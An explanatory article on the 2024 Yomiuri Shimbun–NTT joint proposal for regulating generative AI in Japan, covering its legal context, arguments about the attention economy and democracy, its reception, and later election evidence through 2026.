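# The 2024 Yomiuri–NTT proposal for laws on generative AI in Japan

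## The two companies and Japan's AI rules in April 2024

On 8 April 2024, the newspaper group Yomiuri Shimbun Holdings and the telecommunications company NTT published a short policy paper, the *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, was then the best-known example. The two companies warned that people would lose trust in one another if the technology went unchecked, and that in the worst case democracy and social order could collapse and wars could follow. They asked for enforceable legal limits on generative AI in elections and national security. Japan had no AI statute at the time and relied mainly on voluntary guidance.

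### The signatories and their advisers

The Yomiuri Shimbun is Japan's most widely read newspaper and sells about six million copies each morning. Its conservative editorials carried weight with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, according to *Social Order Could Collapse in AI Era, Two Top Japan Companies Say*, the Greek newspaper To Vima's reprint of a Wall Street Journal report by Peter Landers. Under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and his successors, the paper had pushed the party to raise military spending and deepen the alliance with the United States. This call for regulation therefore came from a paper close to the government's thinking. The Yomiuri also wrote regularly about AI. In a December 2023 editorial on the rush of new products from American technology companies, it warned that AI models could teach people to make weapons or spread discriminatory ideas, and pointed to convincing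 fake videos of politicians.

The newspaper industry as a whole had made a similar case almost eleven months before the proposal. In its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023), the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association warned that AI could flood the internet with false or politically motivated articles and disrupt the "discourse space" on which democracy depends. The same idea is central to the joint proposal, which uses the term *genron kūkan* ("discussion space" in the English version) for the places where citizens exchange information and opinion.

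Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT) was once the state telephone monopoly, and the government still owned about a third of it in 2024. In March 2024, a few weeks before the proposal, NTT began selling businesses tsuzumi, its own small language model specialising in Japanese. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* gives tsuzumi's size as 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), against 175 billion for OpenAI's older GPT-3. An NTT spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company saw valuable uses for generative AI but thought it particularly dangerous when used maliciously to manipulate public opinion.

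Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT had been working together since autumn 2023. *Yomiuri Shimbun, NTT Announce Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024), their press release of 8 April, describes a joint study of how to govern generative AI and calls the document the "latest version" of their proposal. Executives of both companies were in the study group, and researchers from Keio University, a private university in Tokyo, guided it. Keio's Cyber Civilization Research Center acted as the secretariat, represented by Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a law professor, and Tatsuya Kurosaka, a project associate professor.

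It is unclear how much of the text the two academics wrote. The proposal mentions only the center's "support", but the center's notice, Keio University's *Contributed “Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI”*, credits both men with contributing the statement. The vocabulary suggests that they wrote a large share. The proposal relies heavily on the ideas of human dignity and the attention economy, the market in which online services earn money by capturing users' attention whatever the quality of the content. Both ideas reappear in *Proposal on the Role of News Organizations in the AI Era* (2026), published by X Dignity Center, another Keio center, which Yamamoto co-directs. The two companies also remained involved. X Dignity Center's *Advisory Board* lists the Yomiuri's president, Toshikazu Yamaguchi, as chairman and NTT's chairman, Jun Sawada, as a member.

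The proposal was not the settled view of everyone at the Cyber Civilization Research Center. A year earlier, its co-director David Farber had written a joint proposal with Shumpei Kumon of Tama University, *AI の開発・利活用政策についての共同提言*. Writing in a personal capacity, Farber and Kumon (2023) basically welcomed further development of AI. They hoped it would help against poverty, conflict and infectious disease, and called for continuous analysis of its risks, with countermeasures updated accordingly.

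### Soft law, hard law and what lies between

Soft law is guidance that carries no legal penalty. The main Japanese example is *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The ministries describe the guidelines as "soft laws without any legally binding force". Hard law is statute that the state can enforce, and Japan had some that touched on AI. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Kyoko Yoshinaga, a Keio researcher on technology law, gives the example of the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which requires firms that trade at high speed by algorithm to register and manage their risks.

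Under co-regulation, industry draws up and applies the rules within a framework that the state sets or backs. Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms works roughly this way. It requires large online platforms to deal openly and fairly with the businesses that sell through them, but the platforms devise their own procedures and report on them to METI. The English version of the joint proposal calls for a "co-regulatory approach" in one passage and "joint regulations mainly by the media and various industries" in another. The Japanese original, NTT's *生成 AI のあり方に関する共同提言* (2024), uses the same term, *kyōdō kisei* (co-regulation), in both passages. The companies wanted media and industry to take the lead in co-regulation while the slower work of changing the law went on.

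Agile governance is a Japanese policy idea of setting goals and revising the rules often, instead of fixing detailed duties in statute. Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, describes it as a repeating cycle in which an organisation analyses its environment and risks, sets goals, designs a system, operates it and evaluates the results. The AI Guidelines for Business are a clear example. The ministries call them a "living document" and revised them in November 2024, in March 2025 and again in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026). Like the government, the Yomiuri and NTT wanted agile governance. It is compatible with binding law, because a legislature can write broad goals into a statute and leave the details to rules that change every year.

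### What the guidelines asked, and of whom

The guidelines were still a draft when the proposal appeared. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the AI Strategy Council, a body of experts, said in May 2023 that the existing guidance needed revising because generative AI was spreading. The ministries merged three older sets of guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022, and took public comments on the result from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They issued the final version on 19 April, eleven days after the joint proposal. The Yomiuri and NTT did not mention the draft, although the comment period had closed only seven weeks earlier.

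The guidelines address businesses, including public bodies, that develop AI systems, build them into products and services, or use them in their work. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024) lists ten principles. Each business is meant to put seven of them into practice itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Businesses are meant to pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society.

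Parts of the outline are fairly concrete. For fairness, a firm should consider having a person step in at the right moment instead of leaving a decision to the AI alone. For transparency, it should tell those affected that AI is in use, how it collected the data and what the system can and cannot do. Developers of the most advanced systems should also, among other things, assess risks before release and, where technically feasible, mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. The outline is much vaguer about the worry that drove the joint proposal. Firms should recognise the growing risk that disinformation will destabilise society and take "necessary countermeasures", but it is largely up to them to decide what those are.

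The ministries gave three reasons for choosing soft law. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, so the country needs AI to make up for missing workers. Legislation changes more slowly than the technology. And detailed legal duties might hold back innovation. Similarly, according to the 2024 white paper, the risks of AI "should not immediately hinder" its development or use.

A firm that ignored the guidelines broke no law. The ministries warned only that it might lose business if society judged its efforts inadequate. Yoshinaga thinks this is usually enough in Japan. Companies there tend to follow government guidance, she argues, because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support and what the ministries might impose later. Leading firms also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, and it is awkward for them to ignore a text they helped draft. Her argument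 is plausible, but it rests on a general picture of Japanese business rather than compliance figures. The closest she comes to evidence is her remark that many technology companies already followed the three older guidelines. She accepts that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

Her explanation also covers only organisations with a reputation to lose. In November 2023, a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida making obscene remarks, with a commercial news channel's logo, had spread on social media. The guidelines could recommend that makers of AI tools guard against such videos, but they don't cover people who use AI for private purposes, including anyone who makes such a video at home.

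### The statutes already in force

The ministries reminded AI companies that they still had to obey existing law, including the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, intellectual property law and the rules for each industry. One of those industry rules, the Road Traffic Act, permits cars to drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. Japan had no binding rule on AI that applied across industries. According to Digital Watch's *Japan’s AI guidelines promote responsible technology use*, officials considered such rules unnecessary, given the speed and complexity of the technology. The newspaper publishers, however, considered the personal information act inadequate for cases in which an AI's answer contains sensitive facts about someone.

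Copyright law was the part of Japanese law that dealt most directly with the making of AI, and it favoured developers. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text and images, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act removes that requirement when the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments in a work, or to let someone else enjoy them. The Act gives data analysis as an example of such a purpose, and this includes extracting statistical patterns from novels to train a model.

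The exception is unusually broad. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, notes in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) that it covers any user and any purpose of analysis, that owners cannot opt out, and that the developer need not have had lawful access to the work. In the European Union, by contrast, owners can refuse commercial use of their works, and the British exception covers only research. Ueno has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning" and regards this as an advantage worth using.

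The exception has limits, which a subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs had officially interpreted about three weeks before the proposal came out. The subcommittee, whose members included Ueno, published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024 after receiving 24,938 public comments. Under this interpretation, the exception does not apply if the developer also has an "enjoyment" purpose, for instance if someone gives a finished model extra training so that it will reproduce passages from particular books. Such a purpose can be hard to prove. A December 2023 draft listed as a possible sign of it that a model "frequently" produced material overlapping with its training works. Ueno objected that firms might then feel obliged to prevent frequent overlaps before they could rely on the exception. The drafters changed the wording to "remarkably frequently", and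 kept such overlap as only one factor among others.

Under a proviso to Article 30-4, the exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for AI training, which AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, repeats in its copyright guidance. Imitating an artist's style is more contested. Some lawyers argue that training a model on one creator's works alone could fall under the proviso, but the subcommittee kept to the conventional view that copyright protects concrete expression and not ideas. Even if the training was lawful, an output infringes if it is too similar to an existing work and derives from it. The subcommittee would ordinarily presume derivation if the model had trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of it.

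Newspapers cared most about the proviso because they sell access to their archives and, more recently, article data for AI development. A developer who takes the same articles from their websites for free competes with that trade. The Japan Times reported that in August 2023 the publishers' association and three other bodies for magazines, books and photography called the proviso unclear and asked the authorities to clarify it and determine whether the law needed revision. The newspapers also complained that parliament had search engines in mind when it passed the present article in 2018, and that nobody warned rights holders about AI that could write. That complaint is partly fair, but the principle was hardly new to them, because Japan had allowed copying for data analysis since 2009, before any other country.

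### The yardsticks abroad

The European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, though the member states' governments did not formally approve it until May. The act requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate their safety and report serious incidents, bans emotion-recognition AI in schools and workplaces, and includes some rules on deepfakes. The G7 group of wealthy democracies had taken a softer approach in the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as host in May 2023 and which produced a full policy framework that December. Its core is a set of eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, who should, among other things, submit their systems to independent external testing, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan G7 countries develop code of conduct set of principles* describes. The Japanese guidelines adopted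 much of this. The Yomiuri and NTT cited the European laws as the kind of strategy Japan lacked and did not mention the Hiroshima process.

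## What the proposal argues and what it asks for

The joint proposal is a few pages of bullet points. The companies start with the strengths and weaknesses of generative AI, make three main points (on the attention economy, legal limits and governance) and end with an outlook. They cite no studies, incidents or figures, so the argument depends on whether each step follows from the one before. Where the bullet points are too brief to judge, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, one of the two academics behind the proposal, often gives the missing reasoning in his other writings.

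### From fluent errors to social collapse

Generative AI takes requests and gives answers in everyday language, so anyone can use it. The companies consider this a real advantage and expect some productivity gains, especially from summaries, which users can check against the original. But nobody can fully guarantee that the output is accurate. NTT's English text describes the result as an AI that "lies with confidence" and people who are "easily fooled".

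The proposal also argues that if generative AI destroys the payment or other reward that journalists and academics receive for working out what is true, fewer people will do that work. People will then grow suspicious of one another, and trust will fall across society. In the worst case, democracy and social order will collapse and wars will follow.

The claim about persuasive errors is the best supported. The companies give a reason for it and list defects that were well known by 2024, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias and the difficulty of recognising AI-made material. They give no reason for their claim that fact-checkers will lose their reward. Yamamoto explained the mechanism in *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会 報告資料*, slides he presented to a government panel in January 2024. Online advertising can pay more for content that took no work than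 for content that took reporting or peer review. His examples of the former were AI output and *kotatsu* articles, which writers produce without leaving their heated table at home. AI developers may also train their models on reported articles without crediting them.

The Japanese version of the proposal uses the saying "bad money drives out good", which is lost in the English version. When two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. The comparison works quite well because advertisers who pay by the view pay as much for a view of an invented story as for a view of a verified one.

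Yamamoto also supplies the argument linking lost trust to damaged democracy. He told the panel that political debate gets its legitimacy, and much of its good sense, from a baseline of reliable information that opponents share. If the baseline shrinks, they have less to argue from. That is a good reason to expect worse politics, but it doesn't show that democracy would collapse. The companies don't explain how war would follow. A later statement comes closest. *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes foreign governments' use of fake news as a danger to national security, though such a danger falls short of war.

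The companies hedge these last steps with "may" and "worst-case scenario". They also fear that runaway generative AI could discredit AI as a whole and lead people to give up a technology that society already needs. The Yomiuri and NTT wanted rules partly so that people would keep using AI.

### A false story in the last week of a campaign

A hypothetical case illustrates the argument. Four days before an election, someone asks a chatbot for a news report that a candidate took bribes from a construction firm. The chatbot writes fluent text in seconds. The person adds a national newspaper's logo, an existing abuse listed in Yamamoto's slides, and posts the result on social media.

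The story makes people angry, so they comment and share. The platform's software responds to this activity by showing the post to more users, and the author may earn a share of the advertising revenue. Yamamoto pointed the panel to a precedent on X, which was sharing advertising income with users when false posts spread after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024.

Meanwhile, two of the newspaper's reporters spend two days establishing that no such payment took place. The newspaper's denial is duller than the accusation, reaches fewer people and earns less than it cost to produce. Some voters never see the denial. Others learn that the report was fake and become warier of the newspaper, so when it exposes a real bribe a month later, the politician involved can dismiss that story as fake too.

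The argument is believable up to this point. For social order to collapse, the courts, election officials and the rest of the press would also have to fail, and the companies give no reason to expect that. The argument does explain why they single out elections, where they fear "enormous and irreversible damage", since a correction published after polling day cannot change the votes.

### How AI and the attention economy feed each other

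In his March 2026 slides, *情報空間の現状と「情報的健康」*, Yamamoto explains the attention economy in terms of scarcity. There is far more information than anyone has time for, so people's time and attention become valuable and companies trade in them. Toriumi and colleagues add a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Platforms measure page views and time spent, and a quick reaction raises both. Content that provokes System 1 therefore earns more, even though democratic debate depends on System 2.

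The joint proposal traces the problem to the design of computers, which treat the individual as the basic unit of use. The companies don't explain this, but they probably mean personalisation, in which a service records what holds each user's attention and builds a separate feed for that person.

They call what happens next "AI×AE の暴走", roughly "AI times the attention economy, running out of control". They describe only how generative AI accelerates the attention economy. The attention economy also encourages the use of generative AI, because a market that pays for attention rewards whoever can make provocative material most cheaply, and generative AI makes it almost free. Toriumi and colleagues also warn that AI models may take in this unverified material and repeat it in later answers.

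If AI and the attention economy feed each other, taking down false posts one at a time will achieve little. Yamamoto compared it to whack-a-mole, because new posts will keep appearing until the conditions that produce them improve. The proposal therefore goes well beyond a ban on deepfakes.

Participants in Keio University's own discussions differed on how much to blame algorithms. In a Keio roundtable, *The Accelerating Attention Economy and the Future of Social Media* (2025), the sociologist Tsukasa Tanihara described a kind of complicity between algorithms and users. He cited reports that people who simply follow YouTube's recommendations are shown increasingly moderate videos. By his account, partisan videos appear largely because users choose them and the system learns from those choices. The moderator, Eijiro Mizutani, agreed that the relationship was mutual, but had also pointed out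 that advertising gives people a financial reason to spread falsehoods. Tanihara's account weakens the proposal's suggestion that users are simply victims, but doesn't undermine the economic half of its argument.

### Liberty, dignity and information health

The companies base their case on freedom. They write that the runaway combination of AI and the attention economy has already damaged liberty and dignity, and that society must restore both quickly. By liberty they mean autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. On this view, people who read whatever software has picked to trigger their reflexes are not fully choosing what to read. Toriumi and colleagues call such reading non-autonomous. It is hard to resist an influence one has never heard of, and they report a survey in which fewer than 20% of people knew terms such as "attention economy" and "filter bubble".

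The companies appeal to liberty rather than truth. Liberty is a safer foundation because an appeal to truth would have required the state to decide what was true. It also has support in the Japanese constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the freedom to take in diverse opinions and information follows from Article 21, which protects free expression. Toriumi and colleagues also invoke Article 13, on the pursuit of happiness, to argue that the government may not force anyone to read a balanced selection. The government's job is to make sure that people who want a balanced selection can find one.

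Yamamoto calls the goal "information health" (*jōhōteki kenkō*), which the joint proposal mentions in one sentence as a concept that society should establish. The idea goes back at least to Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022), who blamed disinformation on an excessive and unbalanced diet of information in *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて*. In the provisional definition Yamamoto gave the panel in January 2024, people are in information health when they take in a balanced variety of information and pay attention to whether it is authentic and safe, and so acquire "immunity" to disinformation and can pursue the happiness they seek.

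The idea of immunity draws partly on inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people resist a false claim better if they have already met a weakened version of it. Yamamoto wondered whether a slightly dirty information environment would be healthier than a perfectly clean one. Toriumi and colleagues also propose labels that list the "ingredients" of a news item, regular "information checkups", and an avatar that grows fat if its owner reads only sensational stories.

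The comparison with food is easy to grasp, but there is no agreed way to measure a balanced news diet, as there is for a vitamin deficiency. Toriumi and colleagues accept that no single indicator would be enough, and their definition, a "satisfactory level of health in the information environment", is nearly circular. The idea may be good enough to guide schools or app designers, but it is too vague to serve as a legal standard.

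### What the companies want, field by field

The companies' strictest demand is for strong, enforceable legal restrictions on the use of generative AI in elections and national security. (The English version says only "security", but the Japanese *anzen hoshō* means national security.) The companies object to "unconditional" use of the technology, so they would presumably allow some uses under conditions. They also speak of "zoning", as when a town keeps factories out of residential areas.

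Yomiuri and NTT don't say what the law would forbid, or to whom. Their wording could cover a ban on fake recordings of candidates, a duty to label AI-made campaign posters and a rule against chatbots that recommend a party. They give even less detail on national security, which could include foreign propaganda, military use of AI or both.

This demand is also a little surprising coming from Yamamoto. In his January slides, he listed a ban on direct or excessive government intervention among the principles for the state. In October 2024, six months after the proposal, he and Toriumi's group wrote that strict hard law for online platforms would be "neither appropriate nor effective" at that stage, because it might hold back innovation and lead to censorship. The two positions are compatible in principle, since the proposal's demand covers particular uses of AI and the October statement covers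 platforms in general. In practice, it is hard to see how a government could keep AI fakes out of an election without placing duties on the platforms that spread them.

The companies ask only that schools be cautious about AI. They are most concerned about compulsory education, because younger pupils' judgement is still immature, and they want schools to weigh the benefits of AI as well as the harms.

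The proposal is mild on copyright for one co-written by a newspaper publisher. Yomiuri and NTT want the law updated so that people still have a reason to produce sound information. They say the new protection must be enforceable in practice and must not excessively restrict the development or use of AI. They do not mention Article 30-4, the exception for AI training. NTT's own interest in AI may explain the restraint.

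In all other areas, the proposal puts co-regulation and soft law first and leaves open the option of later legislation. The companies want such rules both for data, which they treat as the foundation, and for generative AI, which they treat as its application. In the long run, they want Japan to have a systematic data policy like the EU's, which has separate laws on personal data, platforms' handling of content, the market power of large platforms, and AI. They also raise the question of reach across borders. The English sentence on this is garbled, but in the Japanese version they seem to ask how far Japanese rules should apply abroad, an obvious concern when most leading AI companies are American.

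The proposal makes no specific demand about advertising, even though its argument starts from a market that pays for attention. Yamamoto suggested to the panel that advertisers judge content by its safety and reliability as well as by page views, and pay accordingly. That would address the lost reward more directly than anything in the proposal except copyright reform.

### How Originator Profile works

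The companies argue that law cannot be enforced online without technical support, and the only technology they name is Originator Profile (OP). Tatsuya Kurosaka, the other academic behind the proposal, had said at the January panel that he was actively working on tracing the origin of content and that this would need international cooperation, according to the minutes, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会（第６回）* (2024).

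OP attaches verifiable information about the publisher to online content. Its developers demonstrated it on a Yomiuri article in November 2025 at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The transcript, W3C's *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025), describes roughly this process:

1. Outside organisations confirm that the publisher exists and vouch for facts about it, such as its editorial guidelines or privacy policy. They link these statements to the publisher's digital key.
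2. The publisher uses the key to sign the headline and text of each article. If anyone changes the wording afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. An extension in the reader's browser checks the signatures. When the reader clicks its icon, a window shows who published the article and who vouches for the publisher.

The outside organisations are essential because without them a fraudster could write a flattering profile of himself. W3C's *Authentic Web workshop* (2025) likewise describes profile information that several third parties validate. A single page can also carry several signatures, so a reader can tell the newspaper's article from the advertisement next to it.

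A valid signature shows who published a text and that nobody has altered it, but not that the text is true. Toriumi and colleagues overstate what OP can do when they write that it would let users "objectively ascertain the trustworthiness" of a publisher. Users would learn who the publisher is and what standards it professes, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

In the bribery case, OP would help a reader who landed on a copy of the newspaper's website, because the copy would lack a valid signature. It would do much less for someone who saw a screenshot on social media, because the signature is in the web page's code, which a screenshot doesn't capture. Readers also have to check for themselves, since nothing appeared in the version the developers demonstrated until the user clicked. The icon was green on every site, whether or not the site had a profile, though the developers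 were discussing grey and red icons. A participant who worked for the mobile operator NTT Docomo remarked that users don't pay attention to phishing sites either.

Nineteen months after the proposal, the Yomiuri and its rival the Asahi were still testing OP in their publishing systems, and Tottori Prefecture, in western Japan, was preparing to use it for public announcements.

### The "middle B" and rival AIs

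The companies also suggest, under the label B2B2X, that a business standing between an AI supplier and a customer should reduce and absorb the customer's risk. For example, an American developer might supply a model to a Japanese travel agency, which builds a booking assistant for its customers. The developer is the first B, the agency is the second B and the customer is X. If the assistant invented a refund policy, the agency would deal with the consequences. TelecomTV's *How serious is the GenAI threat to society?* interprets this as a call for firms that deal directly with users to take responsibility.

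There is some sense in this, because the customer cannot inspect the model and may have no contract with its developer, whereas the agency chose the model and knows what its customers use it for. But "absorb" could mean anything from filtering the output to paying compensation, and the companies don't specify which they mean. The idea also does nothing about the false bribery story. Whoever writes that story wants to deceive, and may get the text directly from the developer's chatbot, without an intermediary business.

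Finally, the companies want no single AI to become the authority. They want many different AIs of equal rank that keep one another in check, so that users can choose among them. A voter who doubted the bribery story could ask three chatbots about it and treat any disagreement as a warning. This follows from the concern with autonomy, because someone who relies on one system for all information depends on whoever controls it. Having many AIs would also suit NTT, which makes one of its own, tsuzumi. But the checks work only if the models make different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same recycled web pages, all three chatbots may repeat the same falsehood.

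### Law without hesitation, but in third place

The companies want hard law "without hesitation" in the risk areas and call for immediate measures to protect the discussion space, but they also write that it would be difficult to legislate at once. In the outlook, they put rules and co-regulation led by media and industry first, followed by effective technology and then efforts to revise the law. NTT's Japanese original numbers these items one to three and calls them stages, though the English version could be read as a list of parallel tasks.

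Reading the third stage as mainly about copyright would remove the conflict. The sentence about stages directly follows the one on copyright and uses *hōkaisei*, which means amending existing law, while the passage on elections uses the broader *hōseibi*, which means putting legislation in place. But the press release from Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT lists the stages separately, without linking them to copyright, and according to the proposal itself, Japan cannot immediately introduce even partial regulation.

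A better reading is that parliament should start work on elections and national security immediately, while industry rules and technology serve in the meantime. "Without hesitation" would then mean firmly more than quickly. But the companies don't quite say this, and they set no deadline, so a minister could cite the proposal to support either waiting or legislating.

The Japanese version is also more tentative in places. The English version states "a need for rigid restrictions by law" on elections and security, while the Japanese is phrased as a question about whether strong restrictions are not necessary (*hitsuyō de wa nai ka*). Views are commonly put forward this way in Japanese policy papers. The January minutes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications quote the chair of the AI Strategy Council using a similar form to suggest stronger measures against disinformation.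 In the Japanese sentence, restricting these two uses is also the least Japan should do if it remains unable to regulate generative AI properly. The English translator lost this meaning by attaching "at least" to the wrong part of the sentence.

The difference is limited, because the Japanese outlook states outright that such legislation is necessary. Similarly, the Japanese heading on the technology's dangers says that humans cannot fully control it "at present", and the English heading drops this qualification, but the outlook omits it in both languages. The worst slip in the English is a mistranslation of the purpose of copyright reform. The companies wanted reform to sustain an information ecosystem that includes what individuals publish themselves, but the English refers to "the dissemination of personal information", which suggests spreading people's private data.

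## How the proposal was received and whether its warnings hold up

### What the press made of it

Nearly all the published reaction to the proposal came from abroad. The Wall Street Journal saw the text before its release and called it a "manifesto". Its report, which To Vima reprinted, opens by saying that the two companies called for "speedy legislation to restrain generative artificial intelligence". But the Yomiuri and NTT had asked for binding laws only for elections and national security, and wanted industry rules first for most other uses. The report mentions elections and national security later but leaves out the industry rules.

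Other outlets were more alarming. *AI could crash democracy and cause wars, warns Japan's NTT*, on the technology site The Register, called the proposal an "apocalyptic warning". In Fortune, Morris (2024), *'Social order could collapse, resulting in wars'*, also led with the worst case, but reported the industry rules and the companies' view that society already depends on AI. Morris wrote that the companies wanted "stronger copyright laws", when they wanted copyright updated without excessive limits on AI.

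One of the proposal's claims changed in press coverage. The companies said that the attention economy damages human dignity and that generative AI makes the attention economy worse. The Journal shortened this to a complaint that AI tools are "sometimes designed to seize users' attention without regard to morals or accuracy". Asia Business Daily's *Japan NTT and Yomiuri*, a Korean report on the Journal's story, dropped "sometimes" and put a version of the paraphrase in quotation marks, as if the companies had written it.

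The telecoms press stayed closer to the text. Total Telecom reported both the demand for hard law and the preference for flexible rules, and found NTT's position broadly "sensible". It wanted regulation soon because Britain and the United States had elections due that year. However, it misread the companies' call for caution about AI in compulsory education (the years of school every child must attend) as a call for compulsory lessons about AI. TelecomTV gave a neutral summary that included co-regulation.

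The Journal, Fortune, Total Telecom and TelecomTV quoted no outside experts. Published responses from politicians, scholars, industry groups or rival newspapers in Japan are hard to find, but some may be behind paywalls, so their scarcity doesn't show that the proposal was ignored there. The closest the early coverage came to criticism was the Journal's remark that the companies described existing harm "without giving specifics".

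### Missing specifics, war and lawful speech

The Journal's remark was fair, because the companies named no fake video, no election and no newspaper that had lost income to AI. But a short statement of principles doesn't have to repeat examples that are already public. The fake video of Prime Minister Kishida had spread five months earlier, and Yamamoto had told a government panel about the false posts after the Noto earthquake. This excuses the lack of examples in the companies' description of the problem, but not in their proposed solution, because fake recordings, mass-produced posts and chatbots' answers would each need a different rule.

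The warning about war is harder to defend because the companies offered no plausible route from generative AI to war. The best argument for the warning is that even a small chance of enormous, irreversible damage can justify acting early, but without a plausible route to the disaster, that reasoning would justify restricting almost any technology. Very little in the proposal depends on the warning, since the case for an election law rests on the much narrower claim that a fake can mislead voters before anyone has time to correct it. Still, the warning about war was a poor claim to feature prominently in news coverage, where it appeared in roughly the second paragraph.

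A more practical objection is that limits on AI in elections could restrict lawful speech. A candidate with little money may use AI to illustrate a leaflet, and a satirist may use it to mock a minister. The Journal noted that democracies were struggling to regulate AI-powered speech because their constitutions protect expression. The companies barely addressed this objection, beyond opposing "unconditional" use.

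Parliament later showed that a narrow rule was possible. Under a July 2026 amendment to the election law, people who distribute AI-made or AI-altered images and videos online must label them. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary, this does not apply to trivial edits, or to illustrations and animations that nobody would mistake for real footage, so a satirist's cartoon of a minister would not need a label.

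Photographs are less clear-cut. Daisuke Furuta, editor of the Japan Fact-check Center, gives an American example in *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか* (2026). On the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, the reporter Olivia Reingold posted a photograph from a Democratic gathering in Michigan. A fashion journalist noticed that a handbag in it matched no real model, and detection tools flagged the image as made or edited by AI. Reingold explained that she had only asked ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen it. ChatGPT had also distorted it. Furuta asks whether such a change would count as trivial under the Japanese law, and how a candidate could quickly get a mistaken AI warning removed from a genuine photograph.

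Labels may also do little for voters. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026) compared strong warning messages on videos with the discreet AI labels now common, in an online experiment with 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. Participants rated each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale, and the study also measured their uncertainty. The discreet labels did little to make people more cautious. A labelling law therefore answers the free-speech objection fairly well, but it may provide less of the protection that the companies wanted.

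### What the signatories stood to gain

The Yomiuri had an interest in copyright, since newspapers could charge more for their archives and article data if developers had fewer rights to copy for free. It also had an interest in Originator Profile (OP), a publisher-verification technology that it later tested, because a famous newspaper would gain an advantage over an unknown site if readers started looking for verified publishers.

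NTT's interests lay in AI itself. It had its own model, tsuzumi, to sell, and it was well placed to be the "middle B" between an AI developer and the final user. The Journal reported that NTT's units already sold generative AI products to businesses and that NTT worked with American technology companies. Absorbing customers' risk would cost NTT money, but it could afford this more easily than a start-up could, and cautious customers might pay extra for the protection.

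Fear of disinformation also creates a market for countermeasures. *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' programme for an event on technology against false information, lists among the exhibitors the association that develops OP and two NTT companies, NTT Docomo Business and NTT East.

The companies should have disclosed more of their commercial interests. NTT's English text recommends OP and a variety of AIs without mentioning the Yomiuri's stake in OP or NTT's own model, tsuzumi. But these interests don't make the proposal's arguments wrong. Whether a false story spreads faster than its correction depends on how platforms rank and pay for content, not on who wrote the proposal. Some of the demands, such as restricting AI in elections, also bring neither company any obvious profit.

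A company's interests matter when readers have to take its claims on trust. When a drug company says its drug works, people can check the trial results. The Yomiuri and NTT gave no results to check, so readers had to rely more on the two companies' credibility. Their interests may also help explain why they made no demand about advertising, which earns money for newspapers as well as platforms.

### Fakes in elections since 2024

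Elections held since the proposal test its central warning. The most direct Japanese evidence is GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), on the lower-house election of 8 February 2026. GMO, which protects brands against impersonation, and the AI company NABLAS searched X, TikTok and Facebook for 1,391 election terms, such as the names of parties and candidates. They collected 3,518,661 posts, images and videos, including reposts, from 27 January to 7 February.

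They detected no marked rise in AI fakes during the campaign. Two days before the vote, a Yomiuri editorial, *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026), had reported that many people believed generative AI was making election disinformation worse. GMO did find that the share of AI-generated images and videos rose by up to 46%, and that posts containing them spread more readily on X and Facebook. Much of this material may have been harmless, since a party's own AI cartoon also counts as AI-generated.

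The study probably missed some fakes. The most reliable sign of AI was a visible watermark, which a forger can crop out, and platforms strip most of the hidden data that could show where a picture came from. But GMO and NABLAS both work on telling real from fake, so they had little commercial reason to understate the problem.

False claims were common in the same election, but it isn't clear that AI had much to do with them. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed voters online from the night of the election to 10 February and received 1,793 valid responses. According to Jiji Press's *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026), 921 respondents had come across at least one of five confirmed falsehoods, and about 80% of those who came across false information believed it. The best known falsehood was that foreigners buying flats as investments had caused the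 rise in condominium prices. About a quarter of respondents had heard this, and 89.6% of those believed it.

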